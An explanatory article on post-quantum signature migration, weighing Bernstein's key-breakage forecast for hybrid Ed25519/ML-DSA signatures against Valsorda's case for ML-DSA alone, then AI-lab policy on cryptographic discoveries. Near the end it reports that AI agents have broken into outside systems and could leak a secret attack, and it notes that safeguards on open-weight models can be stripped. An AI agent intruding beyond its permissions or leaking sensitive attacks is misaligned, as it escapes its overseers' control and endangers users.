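Double protection for signatures means that the key's owner signs each message with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA, and the verifier accepts it only if both signatures are valid. In June, Bernstein estimated how many keys an attacker could break each year from 2027 to 2039 with and without this protection. He counts a key as broken if the attacker can forge signatures on messages of their choice.

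He starts with about 50 new ML-DSA libraries and two vulnerabilities in each. In the older study of CVEs, about one in eight cryptographic vulnerabilities was severe. At that rate, a quarter of the new libraries would have a severe flaw on release. If a fifth of these flaws were fixed each year, 18% of ML-DSA keys would still come from a severely flawed library in 2027.

Ed25519 software is older, and Bernstein found only one or possibly two severe flaws in its public record. He estimates that two more remain undiscovered among about 100 libraries, which would make 2% of keys vulnerable in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027.

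Double protection does not help against every bug. Bernstein assumes that one severe flaw in five, such as a memory error, gives the attacker control of the whole program, so that the second signature no longer matters. For 2027 he adds up three cases:

- ML-DSA flaws that give control of the program affect 3.6% of keys.
- Both schemes have severe flaws for about 0.2%.
- Ed25519 flaws that give control of the program affect a further 0.3%.

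The total is about 4.1%, compared with 18% for ML-DSA alone.

The forecast also includes a secret quantum computer, which a large attacker builds in 2029 for a billion dollars. It breaks about 33,000 Ed25519 keys in its first year and twice as many each year after that. If about 1.07 billion keys of each type are in use, Bernstein's assumptions give these totals for an attacker with a billion-dollar budget:

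| Year | Ed25519 alone (millions of keys) | ML-DSA alone | Both signatures required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 17.2 | 193.3 | 43.9 |
| 2029 | 11.0 | 123.7 | 27.7 |
| 2035 | 5.0 | 32.4 | 9.2 |
| 2039 | 34.7 | 13.3 | 13.5 |

An attacker with only a million dollars could break about 134 million ML-DSA keys in 2027 because software flaws are cheap to exploit. By 2039, a quantum computer can break the Ed25519 half of every key whose ML-DSA half is flawed, so pairing the two schemes no longer helps.

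The decimal places make Bernstein's totals look much more certain than they are. The totals depend on bug rates from older schemes, and none of the eight ML-DSA CVEs he reviewed was severe. He also leaves out the effect of AI and assumes that nobody breaks ML-DSA's mathematics. His finding that double protection is safer than ML-DSA alone is more reliable than the totals, because an attacker would usually have to break both schemes even if ML-DSA software were as mature as Ed25519 software.

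The comparison with Ed25519 alone is closer. In Bernstein's model, adding ML-DSA makes keys easier to break until about 2038, because its new code can contain memory errors. The model assumes that one severe flaw in five gives control of the program. If it were one in 20, the result for 2027 would reverse. Bernstein therefore doesn't recommend either option over the other. He expects that using both would be safer if the ML-DSA code ran in isolation and was written in a language that prevents memory errors.

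Bernstein made his forecast before the December announcements. If the new weaknesses extend to Ed25519's curve, an attacker might be able to break the Ed25519 signature without a quantum computer. A cheap attack would leave users protected by ML-DSA alone, but most would still have two working signatures if the attack cost millions of dollars per key.

### The case for ML-DSA alone

Valsorda recommends using ML-DSA-44 alone for signatures, arguing that combined signatures would delay the migration. A draft standard defines 18 types of combined key, and developers would have to agree on how to store them and present them to users. In his view, the only benefit is protection if somebody breaks ML-DSA with an ordinary computer before quantum computers arrive. He makes an exception for systems that can already require signatures from several separate keys, where using both a classical and a post-quantum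 key adds little work.

He also expects very few bugs, because he considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA much easier to implement securely than the older schemes and thinks testing has improved. His opinion is informed, since he has written an ML-DSA implementation himself. However, the three bugs in that implementation made it fail its tests, unlike the dangerous bugs, which tests miss.

Bernstein replies that a few bugs are enough to cause a disaster. Valsorda's own argument for hurrying is that even a 1% chance of a quantum computer by 2030 is too great a risk to users' safety, and Bernstein thinks the same standard should apply to software flaws. He adds that a detailed specification for combined signatures in TLS already exists and needs almost no new code beyond ML-DSA itself. But that doesn't settle Valsorda's objection, which is mainly about the time many organisations need to agree on formats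 and change their tools.

Bernstein and Valsorda also measure harm differently. Bernstein counts keys, and early quantum computers would break only a small fraction of them. Valsorda warns that even one broken key a month could be catastrophic. If that key belonged to a certificate authority, the attacker could impersonate any website whose visitors trust that authority. Counting keys therefore understates the danger of keeping older signatures, especially for certificate authorities. It would make sense for these authorities to switch first and accept the extra work of double protection, since they have few keys and each matters a great deal.

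### Why key agreement is easier to combine

Most post-quantum connections already use double protection for key agreement by combining X25519 with ML-KEM. Browsers and servers normally create new keys for each connection, so they don't need a format for storing a combined private key, as Valsorda notes. X25519 adds only 32 bytes in each direction, compared with 1,088 bytes for ML-KEM-768's ciphertext.

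In its announcement about Chrome, Google urges website operators to adopt this combination. Mozilla reports that post-quantum key agreement protects 52% of the TLS connections that Firefox starts, and that the rest lack it because the servers don't support it. For those servers, Firefox will prefer P-384, a larger elliptic curve, to X25519 and P-256.

Kobeissi has argued that signatures need double protection much less than key agreement does, because "harvest now, decrypt later" has no equivalent for them. Bernstein objects that this is a reason to give encrypted traffic post-quantum protection soon, but not a reason to use ML-DSA without a second scheme. A flaw in ML-DSA software would let an attacker forge new signatures immediately with an ordinary computer. Some signatures, such as those on wills, also have to last for decades, and the signer may not be alive to sign again.

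The lattice papers have since strengthened the argument for combining schemes, which Anthropic and the outside review group recommend. The NSA had earlier argued for using post-quantum schemes alone, but int08h writes of its "newfound love" of combined ones.

### Ways to limit misuse

AI companies can delay attackers by controlling who uses their best models. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April with partners such as Microsoft, Apple and Cisco, and later expanded it to about 200 organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* (2026). OpenAI reserves GPT-6 Cyber for approved customers. These programmes give their members a head start, but outsiders also find important flaws. For example, 007bsd and bshastry worked on ML-KEM libraries with no recorded help from such a programme.

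Restricting access to a closed model keeps its ability to find flaws from attackers only until an open-weight model can find the same flaws. The delay is useful only to the extent that users install patches before then. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, there is enough time to patch browsers and cloud servers, but too little to patch many embedded devices.

Companies can also train public models to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI and Anthropic say they are strengthening safeguards so that their models, including internal ones, don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This is hard to do without obstructing defenders, because a maintainer and an attacker could both ask a model whether some signing code ever repeats a mask. The model could answer but refuse to write a program that recovers the key. For a bug like Dilithium's, however, Bernstein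 has already published such a program.

A closed model's refusal to help find bugs does little against someone who can download a comparable open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In that case, refusals may do more harm than good if they mainly obstruct maintainers and auditors who use closed models. Refusing to design new mathematical attacks could remain useful for longer if open-weight models are further behind in cryptographic research than in finding bugs.

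A third option is to keep the methods secret. OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to their December findings and are not publishing how or exactly when they made them. Google took a middle course in March, when it announced a faster quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic curves. Cloudflare explains that Google published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the algorithm exists without revealing it. Valsorda expects other researchers to work out the algorithm before anyone has a machine that could run it.

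Secrets like this tend to leak in pieces. On 29 November the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's main lattice paper. He had not mixed in any random data, so anyone who guessed the title could confirm it by hashing the guess. The title was public by the next morning, according to thezvi. Cryptographers settled on P-256 as the likely target within two days of the NSA's warning. If they are right, rival researchers now know which problem is worth attacking, while Mozilla still has to guess what it is protecting its users from. Once other models can find the same weakness, keeping the method secret will stop working, even if nobody leaks it.

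Coordinated disclosure depends less on keeping a lead. The finder first tells the people who can fix the flaw, then publishes it later. This works well for a software bug, because a library can release a patch within days or weeks. Disclosure was also easy with HAWK, which nobody had deployed. It would be much harder for a flaw in P-256, since websites, certificate authorities and device makers would all have to replace the curve before publication was safe.

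Waiting also has drawbacks. The mathematician Elliot Glazer, quoted by thezvi, complained that weeks of secrecy about Anthropic's lattice papers had caused unnecessary panic over a result with no practical use. But the delay gave the outside review group time to prepare its assessment. Without that assessment, many readers could have concluded that ML-KEM was broken.

Coordinated disclosure will still be useful when open-weight models catch up, because maintainers need private reports even if others may be looking for the same flaws. But finders will have to allow less time before publication, because each week of delay raises the chance that an attacker finds the flaw too.

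### Whether to slow the research

OpenAI and Anthropic defended their continued research by citing Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, who had argued that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She supports careful disclosure but sees no reason to expect them to stay within one country or a handful of companies. In their joint statement, the companies also said that people trust cryptographic systems because those systems have survived repeated attempts to break them, and that early discovery gives defenders time to act.

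Some people inside the companies have argued for more restraint. int08h quotes a report in The Information that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solution might break cryptography, including factoring, lattice problems and the discrete logarithms that elliptic-curve cryptography relies on. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

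The case for restraint is stronger when researchers are looking for mathematical attacks than when they are looking for software bugs. A company that finds a bug can help fix it within weeks. If it finds an attack on RSA or elliptic curves, it must keep the attack secret until the world has migrated to post-quantum cryptography, and most of the origin servers behind Cloudflare do not yet support post-quantum key agreement. During that time, a spy, a careless employee or a misbehaving AI agent could leak the attack. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have already broken into outside systems. If nobody else would have found the attack before the migration was complete, the research would have made users less safe.

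The dispute therefore depends on how soon others would make the same discovery. The available evidence favours Goldwasser. OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses within months of each other, and models from both companies produced attacks on HAWK in the same summer. However, both are leading American laboratories, and their results don't show how far behind a hostile government or an open-weight model is in this kind of mathematics.

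Even a short delay could help if it gave Cloudflare and the two AI companies time to reach their 2027 goals. It would do much less for organisations that plan to finish in 2030 or 2035, because a voluntary pause by two companies is unlikely to hold back everyone else for that long. The NSA's reported request for small, closely supervised teams is a compromise that would let the companies warn defenders about weaknesses while reducing the number of people who could leak an attack.
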